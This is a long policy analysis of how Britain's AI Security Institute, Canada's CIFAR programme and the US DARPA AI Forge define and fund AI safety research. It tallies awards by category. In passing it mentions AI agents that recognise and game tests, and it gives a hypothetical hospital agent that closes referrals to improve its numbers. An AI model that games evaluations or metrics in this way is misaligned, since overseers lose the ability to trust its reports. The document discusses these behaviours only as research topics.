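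The AI Office also does some of the testing itself. It was one of three members of the international network of institutes that ran cybersecurity tests on AI agents in a joint exercise (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The office has over 140 staff, more than 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission hopes to recruit about 40 more people for the office's enforcement team in 2027, if the budget allows (European Commission, *Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026).

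Grants may still fund some evaluation work. In July 2026 the European Commission promised a call to set up a European evaluation capacity that would cover cybersecurity and start work in 2027 (*Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It did not specify whether the winners would get a grant or a contract.

### Choosing the question, publishing and failing

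The terms of one AISI contract show what a researcher gives up by selling research instead of applying for a grant. Under DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025), the research organisation RAND Europe had six months and up to £350,000 to work out how officials could monitor the risks of AI in critical infrastructure.

DSIT chose the question, whereas a grantee would have proposed its own. RAND could suggest a method but needed DSIT's approval, and DSIT could ask for changes.

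DSIT would own everything RAND produced, while Systemic grantees kept their intellectual property. RAND had to prepare a full version and a redacted one, and DSIT would decide whether to publish either.

RAND's payment depended on five deliverables, from a project schedule in January 2026 to a finished toolkit in June. If RAND had concluded in May that no reliable toolkit was possible, that would have been an important finding, but RAND might well have had no right to the last payment. Under a Systemic grant, the same finding could have counted as a success. The difference is smaller for the Challenge Fund, which paid monthly but required reports against milestones.

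RAND's project is about societal resilience, so AISI also buys resilience research when it knows what output it wants. DSIT wrote terms on ownership and publication into RAND's specification, and the evaluation contracts may have had different ones. Some of those evaluation contracts also left the supplier real choices. For a 2024 contract called "Accessible Cyber Attacks" (Contracts Finder, 2024), the supplier had to plan a full set of misuse tests and justify its claim that the set was comprehensive.

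Contracts work well when AISI needs another 50 hacking exercises, but less well for questions about evaluation itself, such as whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A researcher might spend a year on that question and find only that current methods can't answer it. That finding would help other evaluators, but a contractor would struggle to promise it as a deliverable. The lack of a grant scheme for evaluation probably matters most for this kind of research.

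### One test, paid for in four ways

Suppose AISI wants to know whether a new model can help someone break into a company's network.

A university team with a grant might ask 60 amateurs to attack a practice network, half with an AI model's help and half with only a search engine. The team would design the study and could publish the result even if the model made no difference.

A programmer could use a bounty to build a single exercise in which a model has to break into one server and retrieve a hidden file. The 2024 bounty was for autonomous behaviour, so she would have had to present the exercise as a test of a skill that an AI agent needs to spread.

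AISI used contracts to order whole sets of exercises that met its specification, as it did with Rethink Priorities. Hack The Box had to make its practice networks compatible with Inspect, AISI's testing software, according to Stotles' *Cyber Evaluations*.

AISI's staff could also build the test and run it before the model's release. They have been testing models since November 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models now complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Tests become less useful as models improve, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish a dangerous model from a merely competent one.

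| Route | Who chooses the question | Money | If the test fails | In a count of grants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The researcher, within the call | Up to £200,000 | The researcher can report why | Yes |
| Bounty | The researcher, from AISI's brief | £2,000, then usually £3,000 to £15,000 | No final payment | No |
| Contract | AISI | £545,000 in the Rethink Priorities case | The supplier may lose payment | No |
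| Staff work | AISI | Part of £66 million a year | Staff try again | No |

The contract cost nearly three times the largest possible Challenge Fund grant, yet it would add nothing to a total of grants.

### Misuse tests and alignment tests

One way to sort evaluations is by whose intentions worry the tester, a person's or the AI system's. If the worry is that a person wants to cause harm and the model might help, the test belongs with misuse research. Examples are tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, or whether a clever prompt can get past its refusals. Tests of whether an AI system deceives its users, sabotages their work or evades a monitor belong with alignment and control.

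Hacking tests are hard to classify because a model that can break into a bank's network for a criminal might also be able to escape the restrictions on its own computer. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* puts cyber offence under misuse, but the £5 million contract covers cyber and autonomous capabilities together.

By this test, the four smaller contracts in the first table, worth about £2 million, are mainly for misuse research. The other £7.3 million is mixed. Smarter Society's fund covered dangerous capabilities in general as well as refusals and ways around them, and the department did not publish a split for the £5 million contract. None of the six is only about alignment or control, although the bounty was mostly about these. Misuse accounts for between about a fifth of the £9.3 million and all of it, depending on how the mixed contracts are classified.

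## How other states define safety research

AISI split AI safety between three grant schemes. The Canadian government put almost the whole field into one research programme, so a team working on alignment and a team working on forged court evidence apply to the same funder. American officials use their institute mainly to test models. A military agency leads their new programme for outside researchers and describes the AI it wants as "reliable" and "secure" much more often than as safe.

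The comparison covers only these two countries. It leaves out India, Singapore, South Korea, Japan and Australia, so it can't show how governments in general define safety research.

### Canada: one funder for almost every risk

The Canadian government set up its AI Safety Institute with C$50 million. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, received C$27 million to run an independent safety research programme, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026).

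At a webinar in early 2025, the programme's directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, said they planned to start with known and emerging risks, as Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. These included deepfakes (AI-generated content that looks real), misinformation, loss of privacy, and bias. They put off the question of whether AI much more intelligent than people could threaten human survival, and they ruled out research on AI's energy use to keep the money for safety. CIFAR took a wider view in its own overview, promising work on "both short- and long-term risks". A year later, Davidson included loss of human control among the dangers the programme addressed.

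Alignment researchers could still work within the directors' priorities, which put off existential risk, by studying existing systems. Misalignment is one cause of harm from AI, and that harm can be small as well as existential. The hospital agent that closes old referrals, for example, is misaligned even though it threatens nobody outside the hospital.

CIFAR has announced three sets of awards under its own calls. The first Catalyst grants were worth C$100,000 for one year and supported up to two postdoctoral researchers per project (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Two Solution Networks, which are larger teams that build a practical tool, received C$700,000 each over two years (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). In the second Catalyst round, teams led by social scientists or humanities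 scholars could win up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years. CIFAR expected to fund up to six teams and chose eight (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*).

The table sorts the 20 awards by subject, using the author's own classification based on CIFAR's summaries. "Information" covers synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, sound and video), disinformation, and persuasion by chatbots. "Oversight" means tools that help people supervise an AI system.

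| Project | Researchers | Competition | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling latent explanations from language models | Bengio | Catalyst 2025 | Alignment |
| AI alignment through debate | Hadfield | Catalyst 2025 | Alignment |
| Formalizing constraints on agents | McIlraith | Catalyst 2025 | Alignment |
| Robustness in knowledge graphs | Bagheri, Tang, Fung | Catalyst 2025 | Robustness |
| Adversarial robustness of LLM safety | Gidel | Catalyst 2025 | Robustness |
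| Safety assurance for multimodal models | Khomh, Ma, Goebel | Catalyst 2025 | Evaluation |
| Safe autonomous chemistry labs | Aspuru-Guzik | Catalyst 2025 | Oversight |
| Meaningful control in AI-assisted coding | Cheung, Guo | Catalyst 2025 | Oversight |
| CIPHER | Taylor, McQuinn | Catalyst 2025 | Information |
| Safe use of diffusion models | Park | Catalyst 2025 | Information (uncertain) |
| Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content | Bagheri, Grossman | Solution Network | Information |
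| Mitigating Dialect Bias | Seyyed-Kalantari, Ogbuokiri | Solution Network | Bias |
| Democratic alignment of language models | Possnig, Creager, Lamba | Catalyst 2026 | Alignment |
| Towards socially grounded AI safety | Ratto, Jin | Catalyst 2026 | Alignment (uncertain) |
| Economic foundations of AI certification | Perla, Leyton-Brown, Wang | Catalyst 2026 | Evaluation |
| Information integrity and AI literacy | Godbout and others | Catalyst 2026 | Information |
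| Repetition, resistance, and reinforcement | Sevi, Mekik | Catalyst 2026 | Information |
| Performative empathy and deceptive alignment | Inzlicht | Catalyst 2026 | Information |
| Red-team safeguards against AI persuasion | Wynes, Johnson | Catalyst 2026 | Information |
| Indigenous community-based governance | Lemieux and others | Catalyst 2026 | Governance |

Seven awards are about information and five about alignment. Robustness, evaluation and oversight have two each, and bias and governance have one each.

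The first-round awards were more technical than the directors' examples of near-term risks would suggest. Sheila McIlraith of Toronto will turn written guidance, such as a training manual, into formal rules that people can read and an AI agent should follow. Gillian Hadfield will have AI agents debate questions of right conduct, to test and improve how they reason about social norms. She is more interested in how people with different values settle their disagreements than in catching a dishonest expert, which was the subject of Irving's debate research at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, whose *International AI Safety Report* guided the programme's first choice of topics, will work on a monitor that could act as a guardrail for AI agents.

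Alán Aspuru-Guzik's project on self-driving chemistry laboratories resembles control research because it puts safeguards around the AI system without changing the AI model. His team will add a recorder like an aircraft's black box, AI agents that oversee safety, and a computer model that tracks conditions in the laboratory. But under AISI's definition, control measures have to work even if the system attempts harmful actions, and the same equipment would also be useful for ordinary leaks and fires.

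Solution Networks have the strictest scope statement of the three competitions. According to *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR*, Memorial University's notice to its researchers, CIFAR would not consider proposals that "focus solely on technical solutions" or whose main goal was new knowledge. Applicants had to choose one of two streams, synthetic content or AI safety in the Global South. The notice gives a deadline of April 2026, so it may describe a later competition than the one that produced the two existing networks, but the streams match those networks' subjects.

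These rules exclude most of what the Alignment Project funds. A proof that a training method sometimes produces dishonest models would count as new knowledge, and an improved training method on its own would count as a purely technical solution. The courts network, by contrast, will build a free tool that judges, lawyers and people without lawyers can use to spot suspect evidence. Maura Grossman, one of its directors, wants the tool to detect when its results are uncertain, because someone may go to jail over a fake video. The dialect network will study fairness through evaluation, writing the first bias and safety tests for Nigerian Pidgin, which over 140 million people speak and which models often misclassify as abuse.

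CIFAR announced its first Solution Network in 2021 to find out whether data platforms could help women who work on farms in India. It did not design the scheme for safety, and still advertises it as "solutions for responsible AI". This history probably explains why CIFAR asks for prototypes and partnerships where AISI would accept a research paper. It also greatly affected the funding totals, because the two networks together received more than all ten of the first Catalyst grants.

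### How the leader's discipline shaped the second Catalyst round

CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), the call for the second round, named alignment as a priority alongside synthetic content, the design of safer systems, the study of complex systems and their effects, and risk governance. Applicants could study what "value alignment" means in different cultures, how norms and institutions might guide advanced AI, or how to define safety from society's point of view.

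The lead researcher had to be an expert in the social sciences or humanities. Computer scientists could join a team but not lead it. Reviewers gave the most weight to potential societal impact, at 35% of the score, and only 15% to the applicants' research record. The topic list included alignment, but these rules favored alignment research with a social science or humanities focus.

Clemens Possnig and his colleagues want communities to decide how a model should behave, and they will use economic theory to combine people's preferences. One of their methods is quadratic voting, in which each person has a budget of credits and the credits needed rise with the square of the number of votes. One vote on an issue takes one credit, two take four and three take nine. People can cast more votes on an issue they care a lot about, but only by giving up influence on other issues. This could help decide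 whose intentions a model should follow, but it doesn't address how to make a model follow them, which is the harder problem for most of the Alignment Project's teams.

Michael Inzlicht uses "deceptive alignment" in his project's title to describe chatbots whose show of sympathy makes patients trust them too much. Alignment researchers usually use the term for a model that behaves well in training because it is hiding different goals. Inzlicht will run large experiments to find out which features of a chatbot produce misplaced trust and where that trust harms medical decisions. The research could be very useful to hospitals, but someone who counted alignment projects by searching for the word "alignment" would include it by mistake.

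CIFAR has a separate route for technical alignment research through the UK-led Alignment Project, to which Canada contributed up to C$1 million. Four Canadian teams won C$165,000 each for a year, with a possible second year (Brooks 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). One of their projects overlaps with evaluation, because Bei Jiang of Alberta will estimate how often models fail when the failures are too rare for ordinary tests to catch. If a model fails once in a million conversations, a tester who tries ten thousand has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure.

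With these four, the programme has 24 awards worth at most about C$4.2 million for the periods already agreed. Alignment accounts for up to nine awards and C$1.2 million, and information for seven awards and C$1.5 million. Most of the C$27 million was still unspent or had been spent on other things. Davidson mentions two likely examples of this other spending that are not among the 24 awards, a studio at the Mila institute that works on the risks of companion chatbots and the Vector Institute's tests of 11 leading models.

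### What "trustworthy" and "responsible" admit

"Trustworthy AI" usually refers to properties an AI system should have. Papernot's examples were robustness, interpretability (how well people can understand why a model behaves as it does) and predictions free of bias. "Responsible AI" is more about the conduct of the people who build and use the system. Both phrases are older than the safety institutes, and officials often use them interchangeably.

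Under either phrase, a researcher could check whether the hospital's AI agent gives later appointments to patients who write in dialect (fairness), or whether it repeats details from one patient's notes to another (privacy). She could also work on the problem of the agent closing referrals to improve the numbers, because nobody should trust an agent that does this (alignment). Alignment research is therefore eligible, but alignment is only one of many desirable properties. A funder who asks for trustworthy AI can give all the money to fairness and privacy and still follow the terms of the call.

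Deepfake detection is harder to classify. A tool that identifies a forged scan doesn't make the program that forged it more trustworthy. It protects people's trust in evidence, which is an attitude, not a property of a machine. People's trust in a machine may not match its trustworthiness. Patients may trust a bad chatbot with a kind manner, as Inzlicht suspects, or distrust a good one.

Governments have a reason to care whether people believe AI is safe, as well as whether it is. When CIFAR took on the programme, its announcement cited studies which found that a lack of confidence in AI safety was stopping many Canadian businesses from adopting AI. Régis told Lowey's webinar audience that there would be no adoption if people didn't think AI was safe. This is a sensible argument for safety research in general, but using it to choose between projects favours work on harms that customers already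 worry about, such as fake videos and leaked records, over work on a failure they have never seen.

Funders mean different things by "trustworthy AI". Schmidt Sciences, one of the Alignment Project's backers, uses the term for technical research. *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, its research agenda, argues that frontier AI development still resembles alchemy more than a mature science. The American government used "trustworthy" much more broadly. In July 2024 it published "Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence R&D", a progress report on five years of federal AI research, according to NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research.

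### The American institute tests models

The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has had three names. It opened as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that by November 2026 the federal government was using "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts consider the phrase more aspirational than accurate. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the institute's newest name.

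No grant scheme run by the US Center has been found under any of these names. The U.S. Department of Commerce told it to lead evaluations, including checks for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign AI systems, and to defend American interests in international standards. Grants come from elsewhere in the US government. The House Science Committee (2026) described the National Science Foundation (NSF) as the body that funds AI research and NIST as the one that develops guidance.

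The US Center may also be too small to fund much outside research. Its budget is reportedly $10 million a year (about £7.5 million), compared with AISI's £66 million. The $10 million figure comes from *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, which is not the strongest source. The same summary reports that the US Center has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research.

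The institute came closest to joint research funding on synthetic content. The international network of institutes made pledges for research on the subject at its first meeting in November 2024. The American institute asked outsiders which risks mattered most, how to assess their effects on society and where to direct what NIST called "human and financial capital". It was especially interested in digital content transparency, or ways of showing where a picture or recording came from. This scope covers misuse and societal resilience but does not obviously include alignment. No call for proposals or list of awards under the pledges has come to light, so what the governments promised cannot be compared with what they funded.

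Some of NIST's other AI funding is easy to mistake for safety funding. According to King & Spalding's *NIST Establishes AI Centers to Advance U.S. Manufacturing Productivity* (2026), NIST awarded $20 million in December 2025 for two AI centres run with MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. One centre will help manufacturers adopt AI, which isn't safety research by any of the definitions here. The other will protect critical infrastructure from cyber-attack, which is societal resilience in AISI's terms, but NIST presents both centres as a way to secure American leadership in technology.

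NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its AI consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the change in May 2026 as part of a wider turn away from safety under President Trump. But the consortium's six new task groups include ones on testing, chemical and biological security, and "bias and limitations of generative tools". Britain also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, but British officials had said the institute would not focus on bias.

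### AI Forge

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, recommended a technology programme to advance "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the American military, would lead it with the NSF and the US Center. The plan's reason, quoted by Breaking Defense, was that engineers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

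The NSF had already started a programme on safe machine learning, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in 2023. AI Forge, a joint programme of DARPA and the NSF, followed the Action Plan. According to DARPA's request for information, university teams will lead projects of up to a year, worth from $750,000 to $3 million or more each. The cheapest would cost about as much as all ten of Canada's first Catalyst grants combined.

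The scope statement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), was published in June and sets 15 research challenges under the Action Plan's three headings of interpretability, adversarial robustness and control. Suppose the army uses an AI agent to plan flights of medical supplies. Interpretability research would help an officer find out why the agent sent blood to the wrong base and whether it is about to do so again. Research on adversarial robustness would keep the agent working properly when an enemy feeds it false weather reports. DARPA defines control as building AI systems that "reliably execute human intent", which here means that the agent sends the blood where the officer intended.

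AISI would call most of that alignment. DARPA's control heading includes five challenges, which cover several kinds of research that AISI separates. One challenge is about models that learn the wrong goal in training, which is alignment. Two are about confining an agent that may not be trustworthy and correcting it while it runs, which is control in AISI's sense. Another is about recording where each part of an AI system came from, which is supply-chain security, and the last is about evaluation. Sorting the programme by its headings would give five challenges on control and none on alignment, although an alignment researcher could apply for at least one of them.

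AI Forge treats evaluation as a research problem more explicitly than AISI's grant schemes do. The last challenge under each of its three headings is about evaluation or measurement. Under the control heading, DARPA wants tests that predict how an agent will perform in the field, and it warns that capable agents can learn to recognise a test and "game" it. Under the interpretability heading, it wants ways for people to check scientific results from AI systems whose knowledge exceeds their own.

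DARPA's challenges mostly leave out misuse and resilience. The robustness challenges deal with attacks on AI systems, in which an attacker poisons training data, tricks agents or turns one agent against others. None of the challenges is about stopping a person from using a model to make a weapon, or helping hospitals or power companies withstand an AI-assisted attack. Fairness is also missing, and Canada's courts network and dialect network would both struggle to find a challenge that fitted their work.

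The military purpose also limits the questions that researchers can ask. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data while in use, gives an attacker a permanent way to corrupt the model. DARPA holds that the benefits outweigh the risks and asks only how to make the method secure. A researcher who suspected that armies should not use such models at all would have no reason to apply. DARPA also wants controls that don't slow down a mission, so a slow but very safe method would start at a disadvantage.

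DARPA argues that these problems need public money because they offer companies no immediate profit and so receive too little attention. AISI's founding paper made a similar argument. But eight leading AI companies attended the January 2026 workshop that settled the list of challenges. DARPA's *AI Forge* describes a forum of companies, universities and officials that will identify, fund and manage the projects. The companies may know best which problems they have neglected, but they also have an interest in choosing problems whose solutions they can use.

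DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* said that each university had to send a single response, authorised by a senior officer such as the provost. It was posted on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers read. Small non-profits can't lead an AI Forge project, though they could apply to both the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project.

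In late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the website that hosts the forum, listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The first round of applications has since closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, but no list of winners appears to be public. The programme's documents therefore show what researchers may propose, but not yet which projects the forum will choose.

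DARPA revises the challenges every six months, and the second set has only nine. A copy from November 2026, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, adds a fourth heading, "AI Assurance". It covers checking the scientific results of AI systems that exceed human expertise, which DARPA had put under interpretability in June. It also covers maintaining justified confidence in a system over time, which is close to a challenge DARPA had put under control. If a university won money for the same project in both rounds, a count by heading would show funding moving from interpretability or control to assurance. A new challenge under control deals with AI systems that carry out research and development on their own.

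### The programmes side by side

In the table, "funded" means that the work has received at least one known award. "Eligible" means that the work qualifies under the call but has no known award, and "not named" means that the programme's documents neither invite nor clearly exclude the work. The judgements are the author's own.

| Programme | Sum | Definition of safety research | Alignment | Control | Evaluation | Misuse | Resilience |
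|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Catalyst grants 2025 | C$1 million | Known and emerging risks of AI | Funded | Funded, in a loose sense | Funded | Funded | Funded |
| Canada, Solution Networks | C$1.4 million | Practical tools against synthetic content, or for AI safety in the Global South | Not named | Not named | Funded | Funded | Funded |
| Canada, Catalyst projects 2026 | Over C$1 million | Social, ethical and governance questions about advanced AI | Funded | Eligible | Funded | Funded | Funded |
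| United States, AI Forge, first round | $750,000 to $3 million or more per project | Interpretability, control and robustness for national security | Eligible, under "control" | Eligible | Eligible | Not named | Not named |

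## Testing the drift claim against the money

The drift claim has three parts: ministers framed their funding calls around societal resilience and misuse, the awards followed that framing, and the share of money going to those topics grew over time. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, officials could fund mathematicians while ministers talk about deepfakes. The closure of a mathematics fund could also shift the balance of money without any change in what ministers say.

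Only the British grant record is long enough to test the drift claim. Canada's programme has made awards only since 2025, and the American AI Forge has no public list of winners.

### How ministers framed the calls

The Systemic grants fit the drift claim well. When the scheme opened, the UK government presented it as a way to strengthen society against deepfakes, misinformation and cyber-attacks.

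The Challenge Fund partly fits the drift claim. Ministers led with misuse, but Hogarth, AISI's chair, gave a more mixed list in a statement quoted in SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*: AI systems that withstand misuse, human oversight of autonomous systems, and a society with stronger defences. AISI's four priorities for the fund divide evenly, with safeguards and societal resilience on one side and control and alignment on the other.

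The Alignment Project doesn't fit the drift claim, because AISI asked only for ways to reduce the risks from misaligned systems. The other two calls put resilience or misuse first, but they offered only £9 million of about £36 million in total, so the drift looks larger in the press releases than in the budgets.

The renaming of AISI is weaker evidence of drift than it looks. When Kyle explained the word "security" in his letter to the science committee, published by DSIT, he gave examples of criminal and terrorist misuse and then turned to future dangers. He cited the *International AI Safety Report* on what might happen without "the checks and balances of people directing" AI systems, which is a concern about loss of control.

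There is better evidence of a change in the autumn of 2026. On 12 October, Narayan argued for a "whole-society approach to resilience", according to *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a report from the Emirati state news agency, WAM. Twelve days later, the Treasury justified its AI security package by saying that infrastructure, public services and businesses need to be able to withstand attacks.

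But Narayan also wanted Britain to prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems. A plan for shutting down a runaway AI agent is resilience work against the danger that alignment researchers worry about most. Pairing resilience with misuse, as the drift claim does, wrongly implies that resilience work is mainly about criminals.

### Whether the awards followed the announcements

The best test of a minister's influence is a scheme whose announcement and scope statement describe different research priorities. For the Systemic grants and the Alignment Project, the two documents described the same priorities. Most of the Systemic awards funded research on society, and the known Alignment Project awards all have a declared alignment purpose, but applicants could have learned what AISI wanted from either document.

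The announcement and the scope statement did differ for the Challenge Fund, but its winners are unknown, and it isn't certain that AISI spent the money. The government's contracts portal, Contracts Finder (2025), lists the fund as "closed", which can mean either that a department may still be considering applicants or that it received no suitable offers. The entry, last edited in October 2025, gives 1 April 2026 as both the start and the end of the contract. Research projects last longer than a day, so the date is probably a placeholder. If the start date is roughly right, some of the fund's researchers began work only after AISI had announced the Alignment Project's awards.

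### The balance between the schemes

The table shows the share of British grant money for alignment and control under different assumptions. It leaves out evaluation because AISI never ran a grant scheme for it. Except in the last two rows, the whole Challenge Fund counts as other work, which favours the drift claim. All the figures include private contributions to the Alignment Project.

| Assumption | Alignment and control | All three schemes | Share |
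|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic grants at £4 million, Alignment Project at £27 million | £27 million | £36 million | 75% |
| Systemic grants at the full £8.5 million | £27 million | £40.5 million | 67% |
| Alignment Project at its launch size of £15 million | £15 million | £24 million | 62.5% |
| Both of these less favourable figures together | £15 million | £28.5 million | 53% |
| Challenge Fund divided equally among its four priorities | £29.5 million | £36 million | 82% |
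| Challenge Fund never spent | £27 million | £31 million | 87% |

Alignment and control receive more than half of the money in every row. This remains true after adjusting for grant length. If every Alignment Project grant lasted two years and all the others lasted one, the project would provide £13.5 million a year and the other schemes £9 million, so the project's share would be 60%.

The order of the schemes is also evidence against the drift claim. In 2024, AISI offered grants only for systemic safety. It then opened the mixed Challenge Fund, and finally the Alignment Project. The share for alignment and control therefore rose from zero or close to it.

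AISI kept testing models after it began making grants. This weakens a possible objection from someone who believes in the drift, that the count should start in 2023, when AISI worked mainly on models.

A better reply is that three schemes are too few to show a trend, and the rise depends on one large fund. If AISI had opened the schemes in the opposite order, the same sums would look like a collapse in support for alignment. The rise may also have ended already, since by August 2026 AISI did not expect to run a similar alignment programme that year.

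### Taking out the private money

Companies and charities paid for part of the £27 million Alignment Project, while the £9 million for the other two schemes was public money. If the whole Challenge Fund counts as other work, alignment and control have most of the public grant money only if governments paid more than a third of the Alignment Project's total, or £9 million.

The public share is not known. Two ministerial answers, both reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, call the project a "funding consortium". The earlier one puts its funds at up to £15 million and the later one at up to £27 million, but neither gives the government's contribution. Canada's is the only government contribution with a published figure. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* put the whole fund at $29 million when it stood at £15 million, so Canada's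 $1 million was worth about £500,000.

The public share would fall to £9 million only if private backers had given £18 million between them. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, which leaves £12.4 million for Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and several smaller funds. If the total includes Amazon's offer of up to £5 million in computing credits, the others would need to have given about £7.4 million, which is quite possible for a group that includes two very large AI companies.

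The test was harder to pass at the launch, when £9 million was 60% of the fund. If Amazon's £5 million was part of the original £15 million, the other backers gave £10 million. The test would be met only if governments gave more than £9 million of that, and Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and the other private backers together gave less than £1 million. On those assumptions, alignment probably did not have most of the public grant money in July 2025.

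The UK government invited new partners to contribute research grants, cloud computing or venture funding, and Transformer reported that Anthropic and Amazon would provide computing. The value of donated computing depends on the price the donor puts on it, so a total that includes it is less exact than it looks.

The result also depends on how much of the Challenge Fund went to alignment and control. Let *p* be the governments' contribution to the Alignment Project in millions of pounds, and *c* the fraction of the Challenge Fund spent on alignment and control. Public money for alignment and control is *p* + 5*c*, out of a total of *p* + 9. This is more than half when *p* is greater than 9 − 10*c*. If *c* is a quarter, governments would need to have paid more than £6.5 million into the Alignment Project for alignment and control to have received most of the money. If *c* is half, they would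 need to have paid more than £4 million.

It is therefore plausible but unproven that most public money went to alignment. It is much more certain that alignment's share grew. Even if governments had paid only Canada's £500,000 for alignment, its share of public money would have risen from about zero in 2024 to 5%.

### Counting the security programmes

The October 2026 package is so large that private money hardly matters if the package is counted. Whether any of the package should be counted depends on the definition of safety research. The table adds different programmes to the three grant schemes, and this time includes evaluation as well as alignment and control.

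| What is added to the three schemes | Alignment, control and evaluation | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £27 million | £36 million | 75% |
| AISI's new £120 million, all treated as evaluation | £147 million | £156 million | 94% |
| The Cyber Shield's £25 million challenge fund | £27 million | £61 million | 44% |
| All four security programmes, with AISI's money treated as evaluation | £147 million | £451 million | 33% |
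| All four, counting only money set aside for alignment and control | £27 million | £451 million | 6% |

A range from 6% to 94% is too wide to be useful, so it helps to ask which rows compare similar things. The lowest figure is unfair to AISI because it groups the institute's model testing with disease surveillance. The highest figure comes from leaving out every biosecurity and cyber programme and classifying AISI's research on safeguards as unrelated to misuse.

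The 33% figure is a reasonable estimate of how the government divides its spending on "AI security" in the broadest sense. It is a poor guide to research spending, because much of the money is for operations. For example, the programme that Narayan extended in October builds on two pilots that, according to WAM, helped officials find and fix over a thousand possible weaknesses in government systems. This work is valuable, but it isn't the kind of work people seek research grants for.

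The row for the Cyber Shield's challenge fund is the most informative, because outsiders can compete for that money, as they could for AISI's grants. The fund is for companies and researchers who use AI to defend computer networks. This counts as safety research under the older meaning of systemic safety in Hendrycks and colleagues, but not if safety research has to deal with dangers from AI. If the fund counts, its £25 million would be enough to take alignment's share below half, and 2026 reversed the earlier rise.

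An older security programme has a smaller effect. The government set up the Laboratory for AI Security Research with about £8 million to protect Britain and its allies in what it called a "new AI arms race". Adding this to the three schemes reduces alignment's share from 75% to 61%. For alignment to have received most of the public money, governments must have paid more than £17 million into the Alignment Project, up from £9 million without the laboratory. They can't have paid that much if the project's total includes Amazon's credits.

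A count that includes this security laboratory should also include any missing programmes on alignment and control. The state funds Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), outside AISI's three schemes, and most of its work would count towards alignment and control. The teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* include experts in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. Counting the laboratory but not Safeguarded AI would make drift look stronger than it is.

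### How the method of classification changes the result

AISI has announced 80 awards under the Systemic grants and the Alignment Project. A quick way to classify them is by the scope statement of the scheme that funded each one. By this method, alignment and control received 60 of the 80 awards (75%) and £27 million of the £31 million awarded (87%). The share of money is higher because Alignment Project grants averaged about £450,000, while Systemic grants were capped at £200,000.

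Classifying grants by title can miss alignment work. Of the five Alignment Project awards described earlier, three have some form of the word "align" in their titles. A search for it would miss LawZero's Scientist AI and the Stanford team's work on optimisers. If the search also missed two in every five of the other awards, it would find 36 alignment projects among the 80, or 45%, making alignment look like a minority of the projects when it is the majority. Five publicised awards are a poor basis for an estimate, but a keyword search of a public database could easily make an error of this size.

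Reading each project's abstract is slower but usually better, although summaries of the same project can differ too. Bei Jiang's project won money for alignment. Amii (2026), her research institute in Alberta, described it and another award as work on the "trustworthiness and security" of AI systems. Brooks's summary is about estimating how often rare failures occur, which is evaluation. Choosing between alignment and evaluation doesn't affect the test, because the drift claim puts both on the same side. But someone who took "security" to mean misuse would move the project to the other side because of that word alone.

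Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* lists benchmark design and evaluation among the Alignment Project's priorities, so some of the £27 million may have paid for evaluation work labelled as alignment research.

Three ambiguous awards show how much classification can matter. "AI and Hard Choices", a Systemic award, could move to alignment. The Yale and MIT project on mechanism design could move from alignment to societal resilience, and the Stanford project on optimisers could drop out of the count. The table uses assumed amounts for these awards: the maximum of £200,000 for the Systemic project and the Alignment Project's average for the other two.

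| Change | Alignment's share of awards | Alignment's share of money |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 87.1% |
| "AI and Hard Choices" moves to alignment | 76.3% | 87.7% |
| Mechanism design moves to resilience | 73.8% | 85.6% |
| Optimisers leave the count | 74.7% | 86.9% |
| All three changes | 74.7% | 86.1% |

Together the changes reduce alignment's share of the money by one percentage point. If both Alignment Project teams received £1 million, the share would still be 84%. A few doubtful awards therefore can't settle the drift claim. By comparison, counting all of the Challenge Fund as alignment, rather than none of it, raises alignment's share of the £36 million from 75% to 89%.

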